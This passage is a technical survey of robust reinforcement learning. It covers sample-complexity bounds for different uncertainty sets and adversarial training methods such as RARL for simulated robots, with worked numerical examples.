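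The cube comes from how errors add up. An average over N samples has an error of about the standard deviation divided by √N, and these errors accumulate over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. The variances of the next state's value along a run add up to at most about 1/(1−γ)², so the total error is about 1/((1−γ)^1.5 √N), and the N needed for a given error grows as 1/(1−γ)³. If the value could vary by the full 1/(1−γ) at every step, the total error would be 1/((1−γ)²√N) and the exponent would be 4.

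### Total variation sets can need fewer

For a TV set of radius ρ, Shi and colleagues prove that robust value iteration on the estimated kernel needs

SA / ((1−γ)²ε²) × min{ 1/(1−γ), 1/ρ }

samples, and that no method can do better in general. This is never more than the standard rate. With γ = 0.99, the two rates are equal up to a radius of 0.01. At a radius of 0.1, the minimum is 10 instead of 100, so the robust policy needs about ten times fewer samples than the ordinary one.

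The saving comes from the range of the robust value, which is the gap D between the best state and the worst. From any state, the adversary can send a fraction ρ of the probability to the worst state, so no state can be much better than the worst. One step adds at most 1 to the gap and carries over at most γ(1−ρ)D of it. Hence

D ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1−ρ)),

which is 9.2 for a radius of 0.1, compared with 100 in an ordinary MDP. Values that vary less are easier to estimate, and the number of samples is proportional to this range.

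Needing fewer samples has a drawback, because it happens only when the objective depends less on what the simulator contains. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that a total variation (TV) uncertainty set of radius 1 contains every possible transition kernel, so the learner needs no samples.

Shi and colleagues also assume the same radius for every state and action, and the argument about the range depends on this assumption. For the warehouse robot, the better set had a radius of 0.01 for fast steps and 0 for slow ones. With that set, a robot that always drives slowly is guaranteed a discounted return of 90 while it holds the box and 0 once the box has dropped. The range is therefore at least 90, however large the radius for fast steps, so the argument no longer gives a reason to expect that fewer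 samples will be enough.

Yang and colleagues do let the radius vary between actions, up to a maximum of σ, in tasks judged by their long-run average reward. There, robustness can cost extra samples. Ordinary learning takes SA·H₀/ε² samples, where H₀ measures how much the starting state matters under the best nominal policy. If H_σ is the corresponding quantity for the robust problem, robust learning takes

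SA/ε² × ( min{H₀, H_σ} + σH_σ² )

samples when ε is below about σH₀. The last term drops out for larger ε, because the best nominal policy is then already close enough to the best robust one. With H₀ = H_σ = 30 and σ = 0.1, the bracket is 30 + 90 = 120, so the robust policy needs four times as many samples as the ordinary one. "Never harder" is therefore a result about discounted rewards and equal radii.

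### Chi-squared sets can need many more

For a chi-squared set of radius ρ, Chen and colleagues give the number of samples as a multiple of the standard rate. A multiple of

1 + max{√ρ, ρ}/(1−γ)

is always enough, and some MDPs require at least 1 + ρ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and a radius of 1, both are 101, so the robust policy needs about a hundred times more samples than the ordinary one.

The extra samples go into estimating rare outcomes. Suppose an action fails with probability 0.001 in the simulator. In a chi-squared set of radius 1, the failure probability can rise to

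0.001 + √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.033.

When the true failure probability is 0.001, a thousand samples contain no failure 37% of the time. The estimated failure probability is then 0, and so is the worst case in the estimated set. An error of 0.001 in the estimate therefore becomes an error of 0.033 in the worst case. Under a TV set of radius 0.1, the same mistake lowers the worst-case failure probability from 0.101 to 0.100, so the error stays at 0.001.

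We can derive the rate from this amplification. An estimate of a small probability p has a standard error of about √(p/N), and taking the worst case multiplies it by about √ρ/(2√p). The p cancels, leaving about ½√(ρ/N), so a failure contributes the same error in a chi-squared set however rare it is, whereas rarer failures contribute less in ordinary learning. If this happens on each of 1/(1−γ) steps, and each time affects up to 1/(1−γ) of reward, the total error is about √(ρ/N)/(1−γ)². An error below ε therefore requires about ρ/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples per pair, which is ρ/(1−γ) times the standard rate.

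### KL sets and the rarest outcome

A KL set shifts even more weight to rare outcomes. At a KL radius of 1, a failure probability of 0.001 can rise to 0.22. But if the samples contain no failures, every distribution in the estimated set gives failure zero probability. The number of samples needed therefore depends on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel. It takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome with probability 0.0001 at least once.

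Wang and colleagues proved the tightest bounds so far. For a radius ρ of at most 1, it is enough to multiply the standard rate by

1 + min{ e^(ρ/p_min), √ρ/p_min } + √ρ/(1−γ),

with constants dropped. For a radius between 1−γ and ln(1/p_min), some MDPs require at least

max{ 1, ρe^ρ/(1−γ), ρ²(1−γ)/p_min }

times the standard rate. When the radius is smaller than both p_min and (1−γ)², the upper bound shrinks to the standard rate, as it should, since the set then contains little besides the nominal kernel. Earlier upper bounds did not do this.

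On the icy ramp, uncertainty sets with a TV radius of 0.15, a chi-squared radius of 0.47 and a KL radius of 0.14 all have the same effect. In a long task with γ = 0.99, they require very different numbers of samples.

| Set | Required by some MDPs | Always enough |
|---|---|---|
| TV, radius 0.01 or less | 1 | 1 |
| TV, radius 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TV, radius 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.01 | 2 | 11 |
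| Chi-squared, radius 0.47 | 48 | 70 |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | 101 | 101 |
| KL, radius 0.14, p_min = 0.05 | 16 | 46 |
| KL, radius 0.14, p_min = 0.0001 | 16 | 3,800 |

*Samples needed with a simulator that can be queried anywhere, as multiples of the standard rate, for γ = 0.99 and with constants and logarithms dropped.*

For 1,000 states, 10 actions and ε = 1, the standard rate is 10 billion samples. *LocoMuJoCo* reports a simulation speed of about 3 million steps a minute, at which generating them would take a little over two days. It would take about five hours with a TV radius of 0.1 and more than seven months with a chi-squared radius of 1. The ratios between these times are more informative than the times themselves, because the dropped constants could change all of them considerably and the bounds describe the hardest MDPs. A particular task may need far fewer samples.

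Once the KL radius reaches ln(1/p_min), the problem changes character. Putting all the probability on an outcome of nominal probability p costs a divergence of ln(1/p), so the adversary can now choose any next state the simulator ever produces and make it certain. The robust Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over possible s′ of V(s′).

Researchers call this a worst-path problem. The exact probabilities no longer matter, so the learner only needs to see every possible next state once. Wang and colleagues show that this takes about SA/p_min samples, whatever the value of ε. For p_min = 0.05, the threshold is a radius of 3.0, and the learner needs about 20 samples per pair, up to a logarithmic factor. At a slightly smaller radius, where the probabilities still matter, it can need about 2,000 times the standard rate. The small sample requirement does not justify choosing a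 radius beyond the threshold, because the robust policy would then treat every possible failure as certain, and the ramp would be worth 0.

### Fixed datasets

A learner working from a fixed dataset cannot choose how often each action appears. Let μ_min be the share of the dataset that belongs to the least common state-action pair. Shi and colleagues show that their bounds still hold when 1/μ_min replaces SA, the number of state-action pairs. If 10,000 pairs appear equally often, the two values are equal and the bounds stay the same. If the least common of those pairs makes up only a millionth of the dataset, the bounds rise a hundredfold.

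Jiao and Li prove a similar bound for their robust Q-learning method, which processes one continuous run as it arrives. With a TV set, it needs about

(1/μ_min) × [ 1/((1−γ)³ε² max{1−γ, ρ}) + t_mix/(1−γ) ]

steps. The mixing time t_mix is roughly how long the run takes to forget where it started. For small ε the first term dominates, and it is larger than Shi and colleagues' bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. In return, the method avoids storing a full kernel, which has 10 million entries for 1,000 states and 10 actions.

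Requiring every state-action pair to appear often is a stronger condition than ordinary offline learning needs, because it is enough for the data to cover the pairs that the best policy uses. A robust learner needs broader coverage, because a state that hardly matters in the nominal environment can matter a great deal after the shift. He et al. describe the requirement as sufficient coverage of the states in the deployment environment. Formal versions go by names such as "robust partial coverage".

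Suppose a hospital has records of 20,000 visits, of which 20 (0.1%) were by severely ill patients. Doctors gave ten of these patients one treatment and ten another. If the true recovery rates are 60% and 80%, the observed difference has a standard error of 20 percentage points, as large as the true difference. Choosing the worse treatment for severely ill patients would affect one visit in a thousand at the recorded rate, but one in ten if severe cases rose to 10% of visits. Cutting the standard error to 5 points would take 320 records of severely ill patients, or 320,000 visits if severe cases stayed at 0.1%. When engineers can choose which data to collect, situations that would become common after a plausible shift deserve more than their present share of the samples.

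### Live interaction

A learner that can only act in the training environment faces the same problem in a harder form, because it has to reach the rare states itself. Papers such as *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) measure its progress by robust regret, the total shortfall over K runs:

Regret(K) = Σ from k = 1 to K of [ V*(s₁) − V(π_k, s₁) ].

Here π_k is the policy used in run k, s₁ is that run's starting state, and both values are robust. If regret grows like √K, the average shortfall per run shrinks like 1/√K and the learner eventually finds a good robust policy, but it never finds one if regret grows in proportion to K.

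Suppose a robot crosses 20 icy patches and skids left or right on each with equal probability. Any skid to the right takes it to the main floor, where it earns a return of 10. If all 20 skids go left, it ends up in a loading bay with two exits, one leading to a return of 5 and the other to 0. In training, the robot reaches the bay about once in a million runs, so choosing the wrong exit barely lowers its average return. But with a TV radius of 0.5, a chi-squared radius of 1 or a KL radius of 0.69, the adversary can make every skid go left. The return then depends entirely on the choice of exit, yet the robot needs about a million training runs to try even one. If a simulator could start the robot in the bay, it could try both exits and find the better one in two runs.

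He and colleagues call this an information deficit. They measure it with the supremal visitation ratio,

C_vr = sup over π, h, s of q(s)/d(s),

where d(s) is the probability that policy π is in state s at step h in the nominal environment, and q(s) is the same probability under the worst kernel for that policy. In an ordinary MDP the ratio is 1. For the loading bay it is 2²⁰, about a million. Smaller sets help, but the ratio still compounds along the route. With a chi-squared radius of 0.04, each skid goes left with probability at most 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the ratio is 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38. With 100 patches, it would be about 83 million.

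Their algorithm, Online Robust Bellman Iteration or ORBIT, repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the nominal kernel from all the runs so far.
2. Compute robust values backwards from the last step, adding a bonus to each action that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried it there.
3. Choose the action with the highest total in every state.
4. Run this policy once and record the result.

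The bonus has the opposite sign to the penalty used with a fixed dataset, because a learner that can collect more data should explore what it has not seen instead of avoiding it.

For a TV set and a task of H steps, ORBIT needs about C_vr·S³AH⁴/ε² runs, where A is the number of actions. The chi-squared bound is larger by a factor of (1+√ρ)², and the KL bound also depends on the smallest transition probability. He and colleagues prove that any algorithm has a regret of at least about √(C_vr·K) in some environments. They also construct environments in which the ratio C_vr is 4^A, so the regret is at least about 2^A·√K, a bound that doubles with each extra action. Learning by live interaction can therefore be exponentially hard when C_vr has no limit.

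The experiments are small but agree with the theory. In a test problem with six states, three steps and a fixed number of runs, the learned policy fell further short of the best one as the ratio grew. In another problem, with five states, all the robust policies overtook the ordinary policy once the change in the environment exceeded 0.6 on the paper's scale.

Lu and colleagues show that even exponentially many samples may not be enough. A total variation (TV) uncertainty set can include states that the training environment never reaches, in which case no number of training runs helps. They construct a group of environments such that every algorithm has a regret of at least about ρHK on at least one of them, where ρ is the radius of the uncertainty set, H is the number of steps per run and K is the number of runs. With a radius of 0.1 and 100 steps, the regret stays on the order of 10 per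 run, ignoring constants, however long training lasts.

### When the worst state needs no learning

A fail state, introduced earlier with RFQI, gives no reward and can never be left. Lu and colleagues use a slightly weaker assumption, that in some state even the best policy has a robust value of 0. With a TV uncertainty set, the adversary moves probability to the state with the lowest value. If that value is 0 whatever the robot does, the robot doesn't need to learn how to act there. He and colleagues prove that, with fail states, the worst kernel never makes a transition to any other state more likely than it is in training. Other states that are rare in training therefore stay rare, so knowing little about them does little harm.

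Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm needs about

min{H, 1/ρ} × H²SA/ε²

samples. At ρ = 0 this is the best possible rate for ordinary live learning, and with H = 100 and a radius of 0.1 it is ten times smaller. The saving is the same as with a simulator that can be queried anywhere.

The original warehouse robot satisfies the assumption because a dropped box stays dropped and earns no reward. Adding the *pick up* action breaks the assumption, because a robot that knows how to recover can still earn reward after dropping a box. The assumption therefore suits tasks in which no reward is possible after a failure, but not tasks in which the robot could learn to limit the damage.

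Lu and colleagues apply their method to a shop that orders stock while customer demand may shift. They treat a backlog of unfilled orders above a set threshold as an emergency state that the system never leaves. An engineer could declare such a state in other tasks, but the robust policy would then guard against a permanent failure when the real system could recover.

The assumption doesn't help with KL and chi-squared sets, because there the adversary makes all the bad outcomes of an action more likely, including transitions to states where the choice of action still matters. The practical remedy is to start some training runs in rare states, which many physics simulators allow. The exponential bounds therefore apply mainly to environments where this isn't possible, such as a physical test site.

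### A correct radius is assumed

Every bound above assumes a given radius, and ε measures the distance from the best robust value for that radius. With a TV radius of 0.15, the robust policy takes the icy ramp, which has a worst-case value of 8. If the real success rate is 0.70, the real ramp lies outside the uncertainty set, and the robot averages only 7 no matter how many crossings it has simulated.

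Needing few samples is a poor reason to choose an uncertainty set. Raising the TV radius from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the sample bound tenfold, but it also adds many environments that may be impossible and can make the policy far too cautious. When training data come from a fast simulator, it makes more sense to choose the set that fits the likely differences between training and deployment, and generate the extra samples. The count matters more when samples are hard to obtain, as with patient records. A KL or chi-squared set may then need more data than exist, and the engineer may have to accept a smaller radius or a larger ε.

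### Bounds that remain open

With a simulator that can be queried at any state and action, the number of samples needed is nearly settled for total variation (TV) sets with equal radii. The remaining restriction is that the upper bound holds only for errors up to a limit, which is about 3.2 when γ = 0.99 and the radius is 0.1. For chi-squared sets, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √(1/(1−γ)), or 10 for γ = 0.99, when the radius is between (1−γ)² and 1.

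The gap for KL sets can be much wider. In the last row of the table, the robust policy might need anywhere from 16 to 3,800 times the standard rate, and nobody knows which end is closer. Past progress suggests that the upper bounds may still fall. According to Wang and colleagues, early results for KL sets contained a factor of e^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.99.

*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) gives the first finite-sample bounds for long-run average reward with KL sets and a family that includes chi-squared. The bounds are about SA·t_mix²/ε² samples, compared with SA·t_mix/ε² for the ordinary problem. They hold only when the radius is small enough, because a larger set may contain kernels that split the system into parts it can never move between. It is unclear whether the extra factor of t_mix is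 necessary.

Ordinary Q-learning provably needs the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) in Jiao and Li's bound. They expect that robust Q-learning needs it too, but have not proved it. Another memory-saving method might avoid this factor.

Live interaction is the least settled case. ORBIT's bounds match the lower bounds in the visitation ratio and the number of runs, but not in the number of states or the horizon. Lu and colleagues, and separately He and colleagues, report a serious flaw in the proof of an earlier paper that claimed √K regret for total-variation uncertainty sets without a fail state.

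*ORVIT* (2025) presents bounds for chi-squared and KL sets that involve neither fail states nor the visitation ratio. The chi-squared bound, about H⁵(1+ρ)SA/ε² samples, is hard to reconcile with the icy patches. With 100 patches, a radius of 1 and ε = 1, it comes to fewer than 10¹³ samples, yet the robot would need about 10³⁰ runs to see the loading bay once. A bound this small can hold only under some condition that excludes such environments. The KL bound does not conflict with the example because it contains a factor of e^(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ even for a ten-step task.

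## Training against an adversary

Robust value iteration searches for the worst distribution at every state, which is impractical for a walking robot. Engineers often train a second neural network to find the worst case by trial and error instead. One network, the protagonist, learns the task. The other, the adversary, learns to disturb it and receives the opposite of its reward. This is a zero-sum game:

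max over π of min over ν of E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t, w_t) ].

The protagonist's policy π chooses the action a_t, and the adversary's policy ν chooses the disturbance w_t within a limit, such as a maximum force.

The adversary's budget corresponds to the radius of the uncertainty set. If the adversary found the worst disturbance in every state, the protagonist's return would equal its robust value. An adversary that misses some of these disturbances makes the measured return higher than the robust value, as with RAMBO.

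### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, RARL, which is based on the observation that modelling errors act like extra forces. If a real robot carries 1 kg more than the simulated one, the effect at rest is the same as an extra downward pull of 9.8 newtons in the simulator.

Training alternates between the two networks:

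1. Freeze the adversary, run both networks in the simulator and update the protagonist to raise its return.
2. Freeze the protagonist and update the adversary to lower that return.
3. Repeat until neither improves.

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks and chose where the adversary could push. It pushed the foot in Hopper, both feet in Walker2d, and the torso and both feet in Half Cheetah. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts.

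Even with no disturbance, the best RARL policy outscored the best ordinarily trained one on Half Cheetah (5,444 to 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 to 5,418). It scored about 1% lower on Hopper and a swimming robot, and both policies reached the maximum on a pendulum. The team then changed the robots' mass and friction. On Hopper and Half Cheetah, RARL policies scored higher than ordinary ones for most combinations of mass and friction, and the ordinary policies' scores fell steeply when friction changed.

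The forces on Hopper suggest why this worked. While the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed Hopper upward, which reduced friction. The protagonist in effect trained on a slippery floor, although the simulator's friction coefficient never changed.

Later results are mixed. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained 20 policies per method on two pendulum tasks and scored each policy by its cost (lower is better). On a single pendulum, RARL did about as well as ordinary training under a strong steady push (28.5 against 28.8) and slightly worse under the least favourable masses (21.9 against 19.4). On a harder double pendulum, RARL had the lowest cost of the six existing methods under a strong push. Lee and Lee used a different learning algorithm from Pinto and colleagues, so their results do not directly test the original ones. Engineers still use the basic scheme. *Adversarial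 Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to small uncrewed aircraft, using PPO as the learning algorithm.

### Disturbing the actions

An adversary that pushes on a robot's body needs access to the simulator's physics. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoid this by letting the adversary interfere only with the actions. In their probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability α, which resembles a sudden push. In their noisy version, the robot executes the blend

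(1−α)a + αb,

where a is the protagonist's action and b the adversary's. This is closer to a constant force, such as extra weight.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version is a robust MDP with a rectangular set. This set resembles a contamination set, except that the arbitrary part can contain only outcomes that some available action would produce. Suppose a robot can walk ten steps along the edge of a staircase for a reward of 10, or take a detour through open space for 9.5. With α = 0.01, the adversary makes the robot step off the edge with probability 0.01 at each step, so the robot survives with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and its expected reward is about 9.0. If a wrong step in open space does no harm, the robust policy takes the detour.

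Adversarial training does not protect the warehouse robot in this way, because no action in its simulator makes it drop the box. The worst the adversary can do is make the robot drive slowly, so the robust policy still drives fast throughout.

In the noisy version, the adversary chooses b without seeing the protagonist's action, so its choice affects all the actions in a state together. This corresponds to a state-rectangular set. Tessler and colleagues show that the best policy may have to be random, as in the example of the two doors.

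They also report that training against either adversary improved performance when nothing disturbed the robot. Lee and Lee found the opposite on the single pendulum. With α = 0.1 and no disturbance, the probabilistic version had a cost of 4.2 and the noisy version 8.2, compared with 0.6 for ordinary training. The benefit without disturbances seems to depend on the task and the learning algorithm, so an engineer can't count on it.

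### Disturbing the observations

In a state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP, the adversary changes only what the policy sees, by at most ε for each observed quantity.

One defence, ATLA, alternates between training the policy and training an observation adversary, much as RARL does with forces. Another is the penalty for changing actions that Andam and colleagues added to other methods. They correct an error in its original justification and prove that an attack lowers the return by at most

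2R_max/(1−γ)² × (the average TV distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack),

where R_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, an average distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 200, twice the largest possible return. Like the simulation lemma, the bound is too loose to certify a policy on a long task.

Testing also takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues evaluated each method on each task against 2,328 trained attackers, where earlier studies had used a few dozen to about two hundred. On Walker2d, the policy trained with the penalty alone had a return of 6,129 without attacks and 401 under the strongest one. Its return was only 803 even under the least effective of their three families of attack. Training that policy took about two hours, whereas a full set of attackers for one method and task took 1,382 processor-hours.

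An SA-MDP doesn't correspond to a fixed set of transition kernels, because the harm depends on how the policy uses its observations, and a policy that ignores them is unaffected. This kind of training suits noisy sensors or deliberate tampering, but it gives no reason to expect good performance when the dynamics change, such as on a slippery floor.

### Choosing the physics

An adversary can also choose the simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction, and keep them fixed for a whole run. M2TD3 (Tanabe et al., 2022) does this for continuous control. Its value network takes the parameters as an extra input, so the algorithm can calculate which small change in friction or mass would lower the return most. It tracks several candidate worst cases at once, because a policy may be weak at both very low and very high friction.

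IWOCS, by Zouitine and colleagues in 2024, separates the search for the worst setting from learning the policy. It trains a policy for one simulator, searches the parameter range for the setting where that policy does worst, and adds it to a list. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn action values for that setting, and chooses the action whose lowest value across the list is highest. In the icy ramp example, the first policy takes the ramp, and the search finds a floor on which crossings succeed 70% of the time. The lowest values are now 7 for the ramp and 8 for the corridor, so the next policy takes the corridor. The search finds no setting where that route does worse, so the method stops.

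Each stage is an ordinary learning problem, which avoids much of the instability of training two networks together. But each value on the list is calculated as if the robot will act optimally for that setting from the next step on. In the two-door problem, the lowest value is 3.84 for either door, because a robot that chooses wrongly is treated as choosing correctly from then on. A policy without memory that always takes the same door gets 0 in one of the two arrangements. The search then returns an arrangement already on the list, so the method has nothing new to add to it.

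| Adversary controls | Corresponding set of environments | Does not guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Forces on the body | state-rectangular set of small displacements | errors that no force within the budget can imitate |
| Actions, replaced with probability α | contamination set limited to outcomes of available actions | failures that no action causes in the simulator |
| Actions, blended | state-rectangular | the same |
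| Physical parameters, fixed for a run | parameter set, usually not rectangular | effects that the simulator does not model |
| Observations | no fixed set of kernels | changes in dynamics |

*What each kind of adversarial training protects against.*

### When the adversary is too strong

If a push topples the robot within three steps whatever it does, every action has the same return and the protagonist has nothing to learn from. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from completing the task. The sign of an overly strong adversary is that the protagonist's return stays close to the lowest possible value while the adversary's reward levels off.

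One remedy is to weaken the adversary at first. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) limits how reliably the adversary picks its best attack, then relaxes the limit as training proceeds. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) addresses adversaries that can choose unrealistically hard variations, and aims to restrict training to variations where the task is still possible.

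Lee and Lee change the adversary's objective instead. In their method, CoDRA, the adversary maximizes the ratio

(accumulated cost) / (accumulated squared force).

Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so the adversary benefits only if the cost more than quadruples. Suppose the protagonist's cost from a push of size w is 2 + 3w². The ratio of cost to w² is 5 for w = 1 and 3.5 for w = 2, so the smaller push is better for the adversary. If the larger push also causes a fall that adds 10 to the cost, its ratio rises to 6 and it becomes the better choice. The protagonist's update changes only in size, not direction.

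On the double pendulum, where a fall ends the run and incurs a penalty, CoDRA's cost under a strong steady push was about half of RARL's (2.6 against 5.1). The pendulum fell in 8% of runs with CoDRA, compared with at least 54% with the existing methods. Random pushes during training also helped, but less. When the upper link was heavy and the lower one light, CoDRA did much worse than the probabilistic action adversary (6.2 against 1.7). On the single pendulum, where a fall doesn't end the run, CoDRA had no clear advantage. Lee and Lee leave the reason open, but based on the arithmetic above, it may be that a smoothly rising cost gives the adversary little incentive to push hard.

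### Cycling without convergence

Suppose a robot chooses between two doors and an adversary chooses which one leads to the reward. If the robot always goes left, the adversary does best by putting the reward on the right. The robot then does best by going right, the adversary moves the reward back to the left, and the cycle repeats. The solution is for each to choose between the doors at random, with equal probability.

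Gradient updates have the same difficulty. Let x and y measure how far each player's probabilities are from one half, and let the payoff be xy. If both players update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √1.01 each round, or twelvefold in 500 rounds, unless the probabilities reach their limits first. If they take turns, they circle the solution without approaching it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that most existing methods use updates of this kind. It proposes a leader-follower game, in which one player takes the other's response into account, much as ROMBRL does with offline data.

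For the probabilistic action adversary, Tessler and colleagues prove convergence when the values fit in a table. In each round, the protagonist finds its best response to the adversary, and the adversary moves a fraction η of the way towards an improved policy. The error is multiplied by 1 − η + γη per round, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.99 for η = 1 and 0.999 for η = 0.1, so the smaller step needs about ten times as many rounds. Tessler and colleagues expect the smaller step to be less sensitive to errors but have not proved it. The convergence guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

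An engineer can detect cycling by saving old adversaries and testing the newest protagonist against them. If the protagonist does well against the current adversary but loses to one from an hour earlier, the two networks are probably adapting only to each other's latest policies.

### Overfitting to one adversary

Even if training converges, the protagonist may have learned to counter only one opponent. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) describe a robot walking east while an adversary produces wind. If the wind always comes from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north in that state. It still leans north when there is no wind, and a wind from the south may topple it.

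They tested for this by training several protagonist-adversary pairs from different random starts and swapping the adversaries. Protagonists trained against a single adversary did well against their own and very badly against the others. Protagonists trained against three adversaries did well against all of them.

In the population method, each run uses one adversary drawn at random, and only that adversary and the protagonist learn from it. Because the adversary can change from run to run, the protagonist has to learn a way of walking that works against all of them. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, the adversary's actions were added to the protagonist's and limited to a quarter of the protagonist's own range in each direction. They then tested the policies on eight tasks per robot in which different body parts had high or low friction.

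| | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

*Average return on the test tasks, over ten training runs.*

Training against a population of adversaries helped greatly on Hopper, modestly on Half Cheetah and hardly at all on Ant, a four-legged robot. With the total amount of simulation fixed, each adversary in a larger population gets less training, and on Hopper the benefit peaked at about three adversaries. On a separate set of Hopper tasks with changed mass and friction, training against a single adversary worked slightly worse than training without one. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL's better results came from hand-picking the points where its adversary could push.

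### Attacks unlike any real mismatch

An adversary can reverse its push at every step, so a protagonist trained against it may learn to stiffen its movements. That stiffness is unnecessary if the real disturbance is an unknown load, which always pulls down. Inspecting the learned attacks often reveals this problem. Pinto and colleagues found that their pendulum adversary pushed in the direction the cart was already moving, which was a sensible attack because the cart then had to speed up to keep the pole upright.

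The danger is greater when the adversary acts inside a learned world model, a network trained on recordings to predict what will follow each action. Most such models summarise camera images as a long list of numbers, called a latent state, and a small change to those numbers may correspond to nothing physical. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) limits the adversary by keeping the disturbed prediction within a KL radius of the original and by using a separate detector to penalise latent states unlike those in the training data.

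They set the radius from held-out recordings. For each recording, they find the largest divergence between the model's prediction and the state it infers once the next image arrives. They choose a radius that covers a stated share of these recordings, such as 99%. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the radius covers the same share of new recordings of the same kind.

Seo and Bajcsy checked the method on a simulated car whose position drifts by up to a known amount, which let them calculate which states were truly unsafe. With the calibrated radius, it missed 6.6% of the unsafe states and raised false alarms in 2.3% of the safe ones. Halving the radius raised the share of missed unsafe states to 27%, and doubling it raised the false-alarm rate to 73%. Without the detector, the false-alarm rate was 76%.

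They also used the adversary to train a safety filter, which overrides a robot's planned action if the worst plausible outcome is a failure. In a simulated task of sliding one block onto another, the filter raised one policy's success rate from 44% to 73%. Without the detector, the success rate fell to zero, because the filter treated almost everything as dangerous. On a real robot arm serving a fried egg from a spatula, the filter cut failures from 44% to 13%. In a second test on the same arm, the robot used pessimistic predictions to choose among candidate movements, and its success rate rose from 35% to 70%. Each method had only 20 trials, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

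The adversary cannot produce outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. If no recording shows an egg sliding off the spatula, the worst case won't include it. RAMBO's adversarial model, which is learned from offline data, has the same limit.

### Setting the budget and the schedule

Engineers should base the force budget on the errors they expect. An unmodelled load of 1 kg adds a pull of 9.8 newtons at rest, and 14.8 when the robot accelerates upwards at 5 metres per second squared. If the real friction coefficient is 0.2 lower than the simulated one, a 10 kg robot standing on a flat floor has about 20 newtons less grip than in simulation. A reasonable budget would therefore allow about 15 newtons downwards on the body, and 20 sideways at the feet while they touch the ground. Allowing 35 newtons in any direction would cover the same errors, but also many that cannot occur.

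The engineer should then check that the task is still possible at that budget, for example by testing whether a conventional controller can withstand the largest steady push. If no controller can, either the budget is too large or the robot needs better hardware.

A sensible schedule starts with a small fraction of the budget and raises it whenever the protagonist's return recovers. Neither network should get far ahead, because the protagonist learns little from a weak adversary and has no chance to adapt to one that improves too quickly. In their RARL runs, Lee and Lee switched between training the two every ten episodes, while Seo and Bajcsy updated the adversary faster than the protagonist. These choices need tuning, and the training return is a poor guide because a high score may only mean that the adversary is weak. Vinitsky and colleagues instead chose their settings by performance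 on separate tasks with altered mass and friction. A useful last check is to freeze the finished policy and train several adversaries against it from scratch.

### A guarantee for linear systems

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, prove a bound for systems of the form

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise,  y = Cx + noise,

where x is the hidden state, u the action and y what the controller observes. Costs are quadratic in y and u. The learner has a class of simulators, each with its own A, B and C, and may use them as much as it likes, but gets no real data. Robust training here returns the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the class. In the real system, that policy's expected cost over H steps exceeds the lowest possible by at most about

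√(δH),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here δ measures the complexity of the simulator class, and it grows at most polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and observations. When the task becomes a hundred times longer, the bound grows only tenfold, so the loss per step falls tenfold. Hu and colleagues also prove that for any policy there is a simulator class and a real system in it for which the gap grows at least as √H.

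The bound grows much more slowly than the H² of the simulation lemma because the policy has memory and can identify the system it is controlling during the run. Robust training finds the policy with the smallest worst-case gap, so that gap can be no larger than the gap of a policy designed to learn as it goes. For the proof, Hu and colleagues construct such a learning policy, which tries random actions, discards simulators that don't fit the results, and acts on the most favourable one left. It predicts from only the most recent observations, because with the full history δ would grow with H and make the bound useless.

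Few applications of RARL meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes an exact solution to the training problem, which alternating updates don't guarantee. It also applies to minimizing regret, whereas RARL maximizes the lowest return. The real system must settle by itself when the controller does nothing, which rules out pole balancing and walking robots. Finally, the real system must belong to the simulator class, so the theorem gives no bound if the real motors respond late and every simulator in the class has instant motors.

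## Training across randomized simulators

In domain randomization, the simulator draws new values for settings such as friction, mass and motor delay at the start of each training run. It is the method roboticists use most, and As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, call it the de facto tool for sim-to-real transfer. If ξ stands for the settings, μ for the distribution they come from and P_ξ for the resulting kernel, the aim is

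max over π of E over ξ ~ μ of V(π, P_ξ).

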